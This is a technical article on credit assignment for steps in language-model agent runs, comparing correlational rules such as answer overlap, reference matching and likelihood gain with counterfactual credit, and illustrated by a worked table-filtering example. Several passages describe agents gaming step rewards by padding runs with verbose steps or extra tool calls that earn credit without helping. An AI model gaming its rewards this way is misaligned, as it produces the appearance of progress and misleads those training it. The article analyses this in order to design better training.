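# Counterfactual versus correlational credit assignment for steps in agent trajectories

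## What it means to credit a step in an agent's run

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's actions deserve credit or blame for how a task turned out. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying things and receiving rewards. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trace the name to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and attribute the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward.

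Language-model agents have made the problem pressing again. An agent runs code or searches the web, reads the result, and chooses its next action, repeating this until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. It then usually receives a single number, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which the training method must use to assign credit to every action in the run. Some methods credit actions that correlate with success, while others estimate how the result would have differed without the action. The two approaches can assign very different credit to the steps of the same run.

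A *step* is one action by the agent, such as a tool call, together with what the tool returns. A *trajectory*, also called a run or an attempt here, is the full sequence of steps in one try at a task. The *outcome reward* is the score at the end, and a step's *credit* is the number a training method assigns to it as its share of responsibility for that score.

### A run with three steps

Suppose someone hands an agent a table of orders from several years and asks for the median order value in 2025. Before answering, the agent takes three steps:

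- Step F filters the table down to 2025. It prints nothing.
- Step C computes the median of the table and outputs "41.80".
- Step P prints "The median order value is 41.80".

The final answer reads "The median order value for 2025 is 41.80". It is correct, so the run earns a reward of 1.

Steps F and C contributed to the result, while P only repeated a number that was already on the screen. The table below makes this precise with invented numbers for how often the agent would get the right answer if we kept only some of the steps and let it finish the task from there.

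| Steps kept | Chance of success without P | Chance of success with P |
|---|---|---|
| Neither F nor C | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| F only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| F and C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without F, step C takes the median over all the years, which is occasionally close enough by chance. Without C, the agent has the right table but no median. F and C are worth far more together than separately, and adding P never changes anything. A good credit rule should recover these relationships from the run, which is hard because F left no visible trace while P left a very visible one.

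### From one reward to a push on each action

A language model assigns a probability to every possible action and then samples one. This assignment is the agent's policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward.

The obvious obstacle is that part of each run happens outside the model. Nobody can differentiate through a search engine. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, lay out the standard way around this. The probability of a trajectory is a long product: the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they vanish on differentiation, and what remains is the policy gradient:

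$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation in which the agent chose it, and $T$ is the number of steps. Moving the weights along the gradient on the right makes that action more likely. The sign of $\Psi_t$ determines whether the update moves the weights in that direction or the opposite one, and its magnitude scales the size of the move. Credit assignment is the problem of choosing $\Psi_t$, which is the credit for step $t$.

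In REINFORCE, the simplest version, $\Psi_t$ is the reward of the whole run. If successful runs get a reward of 1 and failed runs get 0, the update makes every action in a successful run more likely and ignores the failed runs. An easy improvement is to subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, so that the update also makes actions in failed runs less likely.

Subtracting something from the reward might seem to distort the training. It doesn't, provided the baseline does not depend on the action receiving the credit. The probabilities of all the actions available in a situation add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others, and the pushes cancel on average:

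$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Multiplying this by any constant still gives zero. Schulman and colleagues prove a version in which the baseline may depend on anything that happened before the action. Such a baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value.

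The most useful baseline is the expected outcome from the current situation under the agent's usual behaviour, written $V(s_t)$. If $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected outcome after taking action $a_t$ and then carrying on as usual, the difference is the *advantage*:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

A positive advantage means that the action did better than the agent normally does at that point. According to Schulman and colleagues, using the advantage as $\Psi_t$ gives almost the lowest possible noise.

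Once F and C have run, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 whether it prints the sentence or answers straight away. If those are its only options, $Q$ and $V$ are both 0.9, so P's advantage is zero, which is the correct credit. F's advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on what the agent would usually have done at that point, including how often it would have remembered to filter later, and this can't be determined from the table of success probabilities.

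In practice nobody knows $Q$ or $V$. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates $V$ with a second neural network called a critic. For language models, the critic is typically about as large as the model, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It also has to learn a value for each token (a word fragment that the model generates) from a score that arrives only after the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the critic for these reasons.

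### One number for the whole attempt

The replacement was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times (64 in the original experiments), and each attempt receives a score relative to the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Every token in attempt $i$ then receives the same $\hat{A}_i$.

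Suppose the agent tries the order-value task eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt scores +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. In the run described above, F, C and P all receive +1.73. In one of the failed attempts, the agent filtered the table correctly but then computed the mean instead of the median. Its filtering step receives −0.58, although it is the same action in the same situation as F. *TACO* (2026), a paper on tool-using models, notes that GRPO reinforces the code in a tool call whenever the run ends correctly, whether or not the call contributed, and penalises sound reasoning whenever a later call makes the answer wrong.

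Moonshot AI spread the reward unevenly across steps when it trained *Kimi Researcher*, a research agent trained mostly with REINFORCE. To promote efficiency, it multiplies the reward in correct runs by a factor that is smaller for earlier steps. This factor depends only on a step's position, so in the order-value run P would get more credit than F.

Despite these flaws, GRPO works well enough that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) recount in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. It works because its errors mostly cancel over many runs. Once F and C are in place, runs succeed 90% of the time with or without P, so over enough attempts the pushes towards and away from printing balance out, and P gets no net encouragement. (The group mean includes the attempt's own reward, which slightly shrinks the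 expected gradient without changing its direction, and dividing by the standard deviation gives some tasks more weight than others.) GRPO still assigns credit wrongly within any single run, so the question is how many runs it takes for the errors to cancel.

How much it matters to credit steps individually depends on how long the runs are. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, puts typical agent runs at 10 to over 100 turns, where a turn is one response by the model plus the environment's reply. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, takes 10 to 30 turns. SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, takes 20 to over 100, and in one reported setup the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If every step in a run shares one number, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens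 of sensible actions after it.

It is less clear how much worse this makes the training signal. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with a single turn, but later in the same survey says that no universal multiplier exists, since the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions in a run relate to one another. The later statement is safer. Wei and colleagues derive an upper limit on the noise that grows in proportion to the length of the run, but the actual noise could grow much more slowly.

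In their experiments, though, GRPO matched PPO only with large batches, meaning many attempts per model update. On short maths problems it caught up by 256 to 1,024 attempts, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. On terminal tasks of up to 64 turns it took 2,048, the largest batch they tried. The terminal result rests on a single training run per setting, and the tasks differ in more than length, so the comparison only suggests that GRPO needs larger batches on longer tasks. Interest in critics is returning. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces GRPO's groups with one attempt per task and a learned value model.

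Shared credit may harm training as well as slow it. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to solve maths problems with tools, using a multi-turn version of GRPO. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a reference model working without tools. The model kept calling tools about as often, but fewer of the calls ran successfully. The paper's explanation is that the model tends to retry when a call fails, so failed attempts at a problem contain many tool calls, and all of them, including the good ones, receive negative credit. The total credit across all tool-call tokens was negative in most batches.

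The decline is better supported than that explanation of it. By the baseline argument, adding or subtracting a constant from the credit on tokens inside a tool call does not change the expected gradient, so a negative total does not prove that training is discouraging tool use.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that it matters where the credit goes. In its motivating example, an agent is asked to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. In one attempt, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. In another, it moves the wake-up alarm and disables one of the two others, but forgets the last. Both attempts fail, so GRPO scores them identically. *ProCredit* reruns the task's automatic checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any new ones that pass. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with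 the same total score per attempt, spread evenly over the turns. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across simulated apps, the agents trained with turn-by-turn credit completed 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 percentage points more tasks on the standard test set, for models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs. The gap shrinks as the models grow, but turn-by-turn credit did better at every size, even though both versions had the same information about how far each attempt got.

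*ProCredit* can do this because its tasks come with checks that can be run before the task is finished, which most tasks lack. No automatic check would show that filtering a table was a step towards the right median, so a credit rule has to determine F's importance some other way.

### Correlational and counterfactual credit

*Correlational credit* is based on features of a step that go with success, such as how closely its output resembles the final answer. Other rules use how much the step raises the model's own predicted likelihood of the answer, or whether another language model judges the step relevant. None of these rules involves changing the step and observing the result, so they need only a recording of the run. This is also why they have trouble with P, whose output matches the final answer almost word for word, while F's output is empty.

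*Counterfactual credit* compares the outcome with what it would have been had the step been absent or different. Computing it requires either rerunning the agent from that point or estimating what would have happened. It also requires choosing what replaces the step and which agent finishes the task. In theory, the advantage is a comparison of this kind, but a critic's estimate of it may not be, because the critic learned to predict outcomes from recorded runs. Zhang treats critics and judges as proxies for causal credit until someone has checked them against real interventions, but allows that a proxy can still be useful for training.

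Two tests apply to every method. The first is whether the credit tracks what the step caused. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) require at minimum that an action get some credit if it caused the outcome and zero credit otherwise. They illustrate this with a small game whose first move leads to one of two branches. On one branch, the last move decides whether the player wins. On the other, a coin flip decides, whatever the player does. If the player wins the coin flip, the last move is followed by a reward of 1 but deserves no credit. A method that relies only on what tends to come before a reward can easily credit that move anyway.

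The second test is whether an agent can earn the credit without helping, which this report calls *gaming*. Training changes the agent in whatever way raises its credit, so a feature that went with success in earlier runs may stop doing so once the agent learns to produce it on demand. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) relays a case from an earlier method, PURE, in which models trained on the sum of scores for individual reasoning steps can learn to collect high-scoring steps and favour verbose thinking over solving the problem. An agent that earned credit for resemblance would have a similar reason to print a sentence like P's in every run.

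A method can fail one test and pass the other. GRPO fails the first in any single run. It does fairly well on the second because its credit depends only on the outcome, so adding P to an attempt gains the agent nothing on average, apart from quirks in how some versions weight long runs. Any rule that splits the reward among the steps loses some of that protection, so it is worth using only if it finds steps like F often enough to make up for the loss.

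## Crediting steps by their resemblance to the answer or to a reference run

*Similarity-based credit* is one way to find out which steps mattered. It scores how closely each step resembles a reference known to be right, such as the final answer, a worked solution, another successful attempt, or a document that supports the answer. The score is then turned into credit, which is usually added to the outcome reward.

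The main attraction of these methods is that they need little extra computation, because they only compare attempts that the training run has already produced. Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *TAPO* that their comparisons take less than a second per training step, or 0.06% of the training time. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, use a small neural network to compare texts, which adds about 10%. The feedback is also dense, since steps get their own scores even in failed attempts.

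Whether the credit tracks what a step caused depends heavily on the choice of reference.

### Overlap with the final answer

The crudest version counts the words that a step's output shares with the final answer. A standard measure for this is token F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|o \cap a|}{|o| + |a|}$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of words in the step's output, $|a|$ is the number of words in the answer, and $|o \cap a|$ is the number they share. In the order-value run, the agent's eight-word answer was "The median order value for 2025 is 41.80". P printed six words, all in the answer, so it scores 12/14, or 0.857. C printed one word and scores 2/9, or 0.222. F printed nothing and scores 0.

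| Step | F1 with the agent's answer | Share of credit | F1 with "41.80" alone | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (filters to 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| C (computes the median) | 0.222 | 21% | 1 | 78% |
| P (prints the sentence) | 0.857 | 79% | 0.286 | 22% |

If the method divides the reward in proportion to these scores, P receives about 79% of it. But P never changes the chance of success, while removing F would cut that chance from 0.9 to 0.3.

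Part of the problem is that the agent wrote the answer, so it can raise the overlap by wording the printed sentence and the answer alike. The right-hand columns of the table instead use the answer key, which contains just the number. C does much better this way, but P could match C's score by printing only "41.80". F scores zero either way, because its output is empty and can't overlap with any answer.

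*MatchTIR* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this same formula to score the agent's final answer against the correct one, which is sensible because the task is to produce that answer. It scores the steps against a different reference.

### Matching calls to a reference solution

MatchTIR trains on tasks that come with a list of correct tool calls. It compares each call the agent makes with each call on the list and scores the pair by tool name, parameter names and parameter values:

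$$S = n \cdot \frac{n + q + v}{2 + k}$$

Here $n$ is 1 if the tool names match and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the share of parameter names the two calls have in common, $v$ is the number of reference parameters whose values match exactly, and $k$ is the number of parameters in the reference call. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the reference solution for the order-value task has two calls, one that filters the table and one that takes the median. The filter call has three parameters: the table, the column and the year. F matches it completely and scores (1 + 1 + 3)/5 = 1. C also scores 1, and P scores 0 because the reference contains no print call. A good credit rule should produce this pattern, and computing these scores took no extra runs.

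It works here because whoever wrote the reference already knew that filtering mattered. If the agent had filtered to 2024 by mistake, the call would still score (1 + 1 + 2)/5 = 0.8, although the answer would almost certainly be wrong. If the agent had filtered and taken the median in a single database query, that query would match neither reference call and score 0. *TIER* (2026) avoids this by giving the full reward to any valid sequence of calls that reaches the correct answer, in any workable order and with any equivalent tools. But it computes one reward for the whole sequence, so it doesn't distinguish between the steps.

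Qu and colleagues point out that using the raw scores as credit would also reward the agent again each time it repeated a good call. They tried two remedies. The stricter one pairs each reference call with at most one of the agent's calls, choosing the pairs that give the highest total score. Unpaired calls get zero credit or a penalty. The softer one lets several of the agent's calls share the credit for one reference call in proportion to how well they match it.

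The pairing determines each turn's own reward, but a turn's credit also includes later rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn. In the order-value run, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer at the end, F's total is 2.63, C's is 1.81 and P's is 0.90, which comes entirely from the answer's reward. MatchTIR then compares each total with those of the other attempts at the same turn number, even though another attempt may be doing something different by turn 3. It also adds a score for the attempt as a whole.

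With strict pairing, the open model Qwen3-8B averaged 39.9 over three tool-use benchmarks, compared with 34.9 for GRPO with only the outcome reward. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 36.1 with strict pairing and 31.3 with GRPO. Soft pairing helped less, averaging 38.5 on Qwen3-8B. Qu and colleagues suspect that soft pairing rewards near misses, such as a call with one wrong parameter, that fail when the tool runs.

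Those gains come partly from extra information, since MatchTIR has access to the reference solutions and GRPO does not. An ablation on FTRL, one of the benchmarks, helps to show how much. Training on the outcome alone scored 34.6. Adding the matching rewards but spreading each attempt's total evenly over its steps scored 36.9, and the full method scored 39.3. So roughly half of the improvement came from the extra information and half from assigning it to particular turns.

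Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, built a similar score for very small models, which they call Sim-RL. It pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls and computes

$$R_{\text{fc}} = \frac{\sum \text{sim}(p, g)}{|P| + |G| - |P \cap G|}$$

where $P$ is the set of calls the agent made, $G$ is the set of reference calls, and the sum runs over the pairs. The similarity of a pair is the average similarity of its arguments, counting an argument that appears in only one of the calls as zero. Numbers must match exactly. Text arguments get partial credit through ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A search for "median order value 2024" therefore scores 0.75 against a reference search for "median order value 2025".

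On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this reward brought the score on ACEBench, a test of function calling, to 53.0, compared with 35.7 for a reward that only marked responses right or wrong. On another benchmark, BFCL, the scores were close, at 51.7 and 51.1. Both comparisons test partial credit for whole responses, because Sim-RL gives each response a single score. It therefore cannot distinguish F from P within a run.

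Scores of this family remain in use, for example in *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026), but developers keep finding ways for agents to earn them with little useful work. According to *MATCH* (2026), a score that simply adds up its parts still gives some credit for correct arguments attached to the wrong tool, so *MATCH* gives no credit unless the tool name matches. MatchTIR prevents the same problem by multiplying by $n$. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards agents for covering the steps of a reference workflow and notes that this "incentivizes verbosity", because each extra call is another chance to match something. It therefore penalizes calls beyond a set budget.

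These methods don't help when nobody has a reference solution. Qu and colleagues give open-ended research tasks as an example where the right steps are hard to determine or check.

### Borrowing credit from a successful attempt

GRPO already samples several attempts at each task. If one succeeds, Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization (SCPO) uses it as the reference. This restores some credit to correct steps in failed attempts, such as the filtering in the attempt that then took the mean.

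SCPO takes the longest successful attempt as its reference and writes out each step as text, combining the action with what the environment returned. A frozen network (one that training leaves unchanged) then rates the similarity of every failed step to every reference step from 0 to 1. A failed step earns credit only if two conditions hold:

- Its similarity to a reference step, $M$, reaches the threshold of 0.6.
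- That reference step lies further along than any that has already given out credit.

The credit is

$$r = \frac{\max(0,\; M - 0.4)}{1 - 0.4}$$

so a similarity of 0.6 earns 0.33 and a perfect match earns 1. SCPO multiplies this by a fixed weight and adds it to the step's own return. The score for the attempt as a whole stays as it was, so a failed attempt still counts as a failure.

The forward-only rule prevents an agent from earning credit repeatedly for actions such as opening the same drawer. "Forward" refers to the order of the steps in the reference. By default, SCPO goes through the steps of the failed attempt in whatever order the training software produces when it rearranges them by length to balance the load across processors. Xu and colleagues report 93.7% success with this order and 90.4% with chronological order on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. Dropping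 the forward-only rule gave 90.1%. But the 93.7% has a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three training runs, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

The overall gains are larger. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, SCPO reached 93.7% on ALFWorld and 74.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO, the method it builds on. GiGPO compares steps that different attempts took from the same environment state. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCPO's margins over GiGPO were 4.5 and 4.7 points. Xu and colleagues copied the GiGPO figures from its original paper instead of rerunning it, though they used the same training settings.

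In the failed order-value attempt, SCPO would correctly give the filtering step the full credit of 1, because it is identical to F. The next step ruined the attempt, but code that takes a mean and prints a number looks much like code that takes a median and prints a number. If the network rated the pair at 0.8, that step would earn 0.67. Choosing the longest successful attempt as the reference also makes the reference more likely to contain padding like P. A failed attempt could then earn credit for printing its own wrong answer in a similar sentence.

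Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their credit "is not causal verification" and that two steps may look alike but have different effects. They saw no clear improvement from the method on maths and code. Household tasks suit it better because the actions and responses come from templates. In a sample from early in training on ALFWorld, 74% of the failed steps that earned credit were exact copies of a step in a successful attempt.

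### TAPO's "counterfactual witness"

TAPO also looks for tool calls in failed attempts that resemble calls in successful ones, but Dong and colleagues describe this comparison in causal terms. They train agents to answer questions about images using reverse image search, text search, and a tool that zooms in on part of the image. If a call in a failed attempt closely matches a call in a successful attempt at the same question, they refer to the successful attempt as a "counterfactual witness" that the failed attempt's call was useful. At a moderate similarity threshold, over half of the failed attempts contain at least one such match.

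TAPO then reduces the penalty on the matching call:

$$A_k = \min\left(\hat{A} + \beta \cdot \text{sim} \cdot \text{sup} \cdot \text{Adv},\; 0\right)$$

$\hat{A}$ is the negative score that GRPO gave the failed attempt, and Adv is the average score of the matching calls in successful attempts. Sim is the similarity of the calls, and sup, the coverage, is the share of successful attempts that contain a matching call. The factor $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The minimum caps the result at 0, so a call in a failed attempt can lose its penalty but never earn positive credit.

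Despite its name, the witness shows only that an agent can make the call and still succeed, which is also true of P. Finding out whether the call changed the outcome requires knowing what happens without it, which TAPO does not test.

Suppose an agent tries a question eight times and succeeds twice, so that successes score +1.73 and failures −0.58 as before. It makes a certain text search in four of the attempts, one of which succeeds. One of the four attempts without the search also succeeds, so the search made no visible difference. GRPO's total credit for the search is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. Under TAPO with $\beta$ = 0.25, the coverage is one half, and the penalty on each of the three searches in failed attempts shrinks from −0.58 to −0.36. The total is now +0.65, so training encourages the search even though attempts with it succeeded no more often than attempts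 without it.

Dong and colleagues justify the correction by arguing that GRPO's credit for a call in a failed attempt leaves out the cases where the same call leads to success. This is true for a single attempt, but GRPO counts those cases when it credits the successful attempts. TAPO counts them a second time and makes no matching correction to the successful attempts. SCPO is similarly one-sided because it adds credit only to failed steps that resemble the reference.

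Coverage does not fix this, because it ignores how many *failed* attempts contain the call. The clearest case is reverse image search, which takes no parameters, so any two image searches for the same question have a similarity of 1. Nearly every successful attempt includes one, and these searches receive the largest corrections of the three tools. If nearly every failed attempt also includes one, the searches explain very little about why some attempts succeeded.

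The method also assumes what Dong and colleagues call *parameter determinism*, which means that the parameters of a call mostly determine what useful information it is meant to find, whatever else has happened in the run. This is plausible for a reverse search on a fixed image or for zooming in on a fixed region. It is also reasonable for text searches over an unchanging collection, such as the local copy of Wikipedia used in TAPO's training. Even there, a search helps little if the agent already has the information.

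The assumption fails when a tool's result depends on earlier steps. Step C is the same command with or without F before it, but it raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.9 after F and only from 0.1 to 0.3 without F. Code, databases and other tools that keep state between calls tend to behave like this.

An agent can also use similar parameters to look for different information. TAPO compares text searches by the words and letter pairs they share, and treats searches in successful attempts as equivalent if they score 0.8 or higher. Two searches of eight content words that differ only in the year score about 0.86.

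Still, adding TAPO to GRPO training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average over seven benchmarks from 56.3% to 59.6%. TAPO may have helped by crediting the right calls, or by making tool use in general less risky for the agent. Under plain GRPO, the number of tool calls fell steadily during training, and TAPO reversed the decline. More tool calls alone might raise accuracy on questions that require searching.

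One ablation suggests that it matters which calls get credit. With $\beta$ = 1, removing the coverage factor cut the average from 59.7% to 55.0%, which is below plain GRPO. But removing it also makes the corrections larger, so the drop might come from their size. Giving the same amount of credit to randomly chosen calls would be a cleaner test, and a later section describes such an experiment.

### Tracing documents to the step that found them

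Search agents often cite their sources, which offers a more specific link between a step and the answer. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STAMP*, use the citations to work out which search turned up the evidence. Each of their training questions comes with a map of the facts needed to answer it, consisting of hidden entities and the relations between them. The credit then takes four steps to compute:

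1. A language model checks whether each document cited in the answer supports one of the entities or relations.
2. Each supported entity or relation is worth 0.03, which its supporting documents share equally.
3. Each document passes its share to the step where its address first appeared in the run. Later steps that come across it again get nothing.
4. A step's total, $c$, can be at most 0.10.

STAMP uses $c$ to adjust the score $A$ that GRPO gave the whole attempt:

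$$\tilde{A} = A\,(1 + \text{sign}(A)\, c)$$

A step that has found two pieces of evidence has $c$ = 0.06. Its credit rises from +1.73 to about +1.84 in a successful attempt, and its penalty shrinks from −0.58 to about −0.54 in a failed one. The adjustment never exceeds 10% or changes the sign of the credit.

The first-appearance rule gives no credit for repetition. If we traced the number 41.80 through the order-value run in the same way, C would get credit for producing it and P would get none for repeating it. F would still get none, because it exposed no part of the answer. A step can also be the first to expose information without being necessary. If the agent would have found the document two searches later anyway, removing the first search would have made little difference.

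Xu and colleagues tested STAMP on three benchmarks of difficult web research, using a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters:

| Training method | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.9 | 30.8 | 70.0 |
| STAMP | 20.9 | 36.3 | 73.0 |
| STAMP, crediting every step that meets a supporting document | 19.2 | 31.1 | 71.0 |
| STAMP, with literal word matching | 15.6 | 26.6 | 65.0 |
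| STAMP, with the cap raised to 0.15 | 16.3 | 27.7 | 65.0 |

The row for literal matching comes closest here to testing the overlap score from the order-value example. Literal matching counts a document as support if the names and keywords appear in its text, without checking that it backs up the claim. The resulting agent did worse than one with no step credit. Both methods reward text for containing the right words, but the result does not carry over directly because the overlap score compares outputs with the answer, while literal matching compares documents with known facts.

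The table also gives some reason for caution about STAMP. Raising the cap from 0.10 to 0.15 turns a gain into a clear loss. Lowering the value of each piece of evidence from 0.03 to 0.01 should bring STAMP closer to GRPO, but that version scored 17.8, 29.4 and 69.0, slightly below GRPO on every benchmark. Differences of about a point may therefore be noise between training runs, which makes the 2-point gain on BrowseComp less convincing than the 5.5-point gain on its Chinese counterpart. However, STAMP also raised the overall score, by 1.2 and 2.4 points, when Xu and colleagues combined it with each of two other outcome rewards.

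In their analysis of the runs, 83.5% of the steps in correct attempts yielded no evidence, while 7.0% of the steps in incorrect attempts yielded some. A step counts as yielding evidence only if it is the first to turn up a document that the final answer cites and that supports a fact on the map. Opening a document that an earlier search had listed does not count, and neither does ruling out a wrong candidate, so the 83.5% can include steps that helped the search.

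*ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition and gets very different results. It has a language model work backwards from the correct answer to the clues needed to reach it, then scores each step against those clues. A step starts at 1.0, gains 0.8 for finding or confirming a clue, gains 0.4 for ruling out a wrong candidate, and loses 0.8 for dismissing a correct clue. By this measure, only about 4% of the steps in successful attempts score below 1.0, and nearly 10% of those in failed attempts score above it. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these scores reached 37.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 33.5% with standard GRPO.

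The share of steps in successful attempts that look unhelpful is 83.5% if a helpful step must find new evidence, and 4% if it only has to avoid an obvious mistake. Neither figure measures how many steps the agent could have skipped and still found the answer.

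## Crediting steps by likelihood shifts and by judges that read the whole run

Similarity scores depend on how a step's text looks. A language model can instead read the run and predict, for example, how likely the correct answer has become, how likely an action was given the outcome, or which steps were responsible for a failure. Several recent methods turn these predictions into credit. They work from recorded runs, so they avoid the extra computation of replay, which restores the situation before a step and runs the agent again from there.

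### The rise in the answer's likelihood

*Information gain* credits a step for making the correct answer easier to predict. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use it to train agents that answer questions with a search tool. A frozen copy of the agent, called the teacher, reads the run up to a given step. TIPS then computes the log-probability that the teacher assigns to the correct answer:

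$$\Phi(S_k) = \log \sum_m p_{\text{teacher}}(A^{(m)} \mid S_k)$$

Here $S_k$ is the text of the run up to and including step $k$, and the sum covers every accepted form of the answer. The credit for step $k$ is the change in this quantity,

$$\Delta_k = \alpha\,[\Phi(S_k) - \Phi(S_{k-1})]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the credit.

Suppose that in the order-value run the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 at the start. With $\alpha$ = 1 and natural logarithms, the credits might be:

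| Step | Probability of the answer after the step | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| F (filters to 2025) | 0.02 | 0 |
| C (computes the median) | 0.80 | 3.69 |
| P (prints the sentence) | 0.95 | 0.17 |

P now gets about 4% of the total, compared with 79% when the score was word overlap with the agent's answer. Repeating the number can't get much credit, because after C the log-probability can rise by at most 0.22 before the answer is certain.

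F still receives no credit, although C depends on it. The teacher's input contains no useful number until C prints one, so C receives credit for the whole rise. If C had stored the median without printing it and P had been the first step to display it, C would also have received 0 and P would have received 3.86. PPO, which TIPS uses for training, passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so F would share in C's credit, but a useless step between F and C would receive the same share.

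Xie and colleagues describe their credits as counterfactual, "leave-one-out" increments, but TIPS compares the text before each step with the text after it and never removes a step from the finished run. Deleting C's output from the finished run would probably barely lower the teacher's probability, because P's sentence would still contain the number. The teacher's probability of the answer also differs from the agent's chance of success, since P raises the first from 0.80 to 0.95 and leaves the second at 0.9.

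The credit also depends heavily on which model reads the run. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Llama3.1-8B as the teacher, the agent scored 22% below plain PPO, but it scored 12% above PPO when the teacher was a copy of itself. They conclude that the teacher's similarity to the agent matters more than how capable the teacher is. In one of their examples, a search returned the right answer, *Watchmen*, but still got negative credit, which they suspect was noise.

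### Why TIPS can be safe and still say little about steps

TIPS partly protects against agents that collect credit for its own sake. When we add up the credits from step $k$ to the end of the run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $\alpha$ times the difference between the final $\Phi$ and the $\Phi$ before step $k$. If the final $\Phi$ is zero, the sum is $-\alpha\Phi(S_{k-1})$, which is a baseline because it depends only on what happened before the step. An agent would then gain nothing on average by printing P. In theory, TIPS can only make the training signal less noisy.

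The guarantee has a gap, though. Xie and colleagues write that subtracting a constant always makes the final value of $\Phi$ zero, but one constant can't do this for runs that end with different values. If training leaves those differences in, a run that ends at 0.95 gets 0.17$\alpha$ more reward than one that ends at 0.80, so printing P slightly increases the reward.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TIPS raised the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, from 37.3% with PPO to 41.7%. Across five models, the relative gains ranged from 7.3% to 34.0%. Scoring the steps added about 12% to the computation and 16–18% to the training time. The training curves suggest that TIPS mainly steadies training, since PPO's accuracy drifted downwards partway through training on several benchmarks and that of TIPS did not. A variant that credited only new highs in the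 likelihood, and never penalised a step for lowering it, scored 35.2%, below PPO. Xie and colleagues suspect that the negative credits carry useful information.

### Information gain without a known answer

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*, apply the same idea to recorded runs on GitHub, Notion and PostgreSQL, where they assume that no answer key or automatic check is available. A language model reads the tool calls and their results and writes down the task that the run actually accomplished, which may differ from the one the agent was given. The credit for a step is the rise in the log-likelihood of this inferred task:

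$$w_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{I} \mid \text{steps up to } t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{I} \mid \text{steps before } t)}$$

$\hat{I}$ is the text of the inferred task and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the scoring model. AgentBrew sets negative credits to zero, rescales the rest so that the largest in each run is 2, and trains the agent to imitate its recorded actions in proportion to these weights.

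F would probably do better here. If the inferred task is "Find the median order value for 2025", F's command makes that text easier to predict because it mentions the year. But this credit would come from the command's wording. A command that filtered a copy of the table that C never used would contain the same words, and it could get the same credit if the model inferring the task missed the mistake.

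Lyu and colleagues argue that a step which temporarily raises uncertainty needs no separate credit, because the credit for the later step that resolves the uncertainty already includes the earlier step's value. The total stays correct, but the step that made progress possible loses credit to the later one where the progress becomes visible. They acknowledge that their measure "may not capture all causal effects" when actions are highly entangled.

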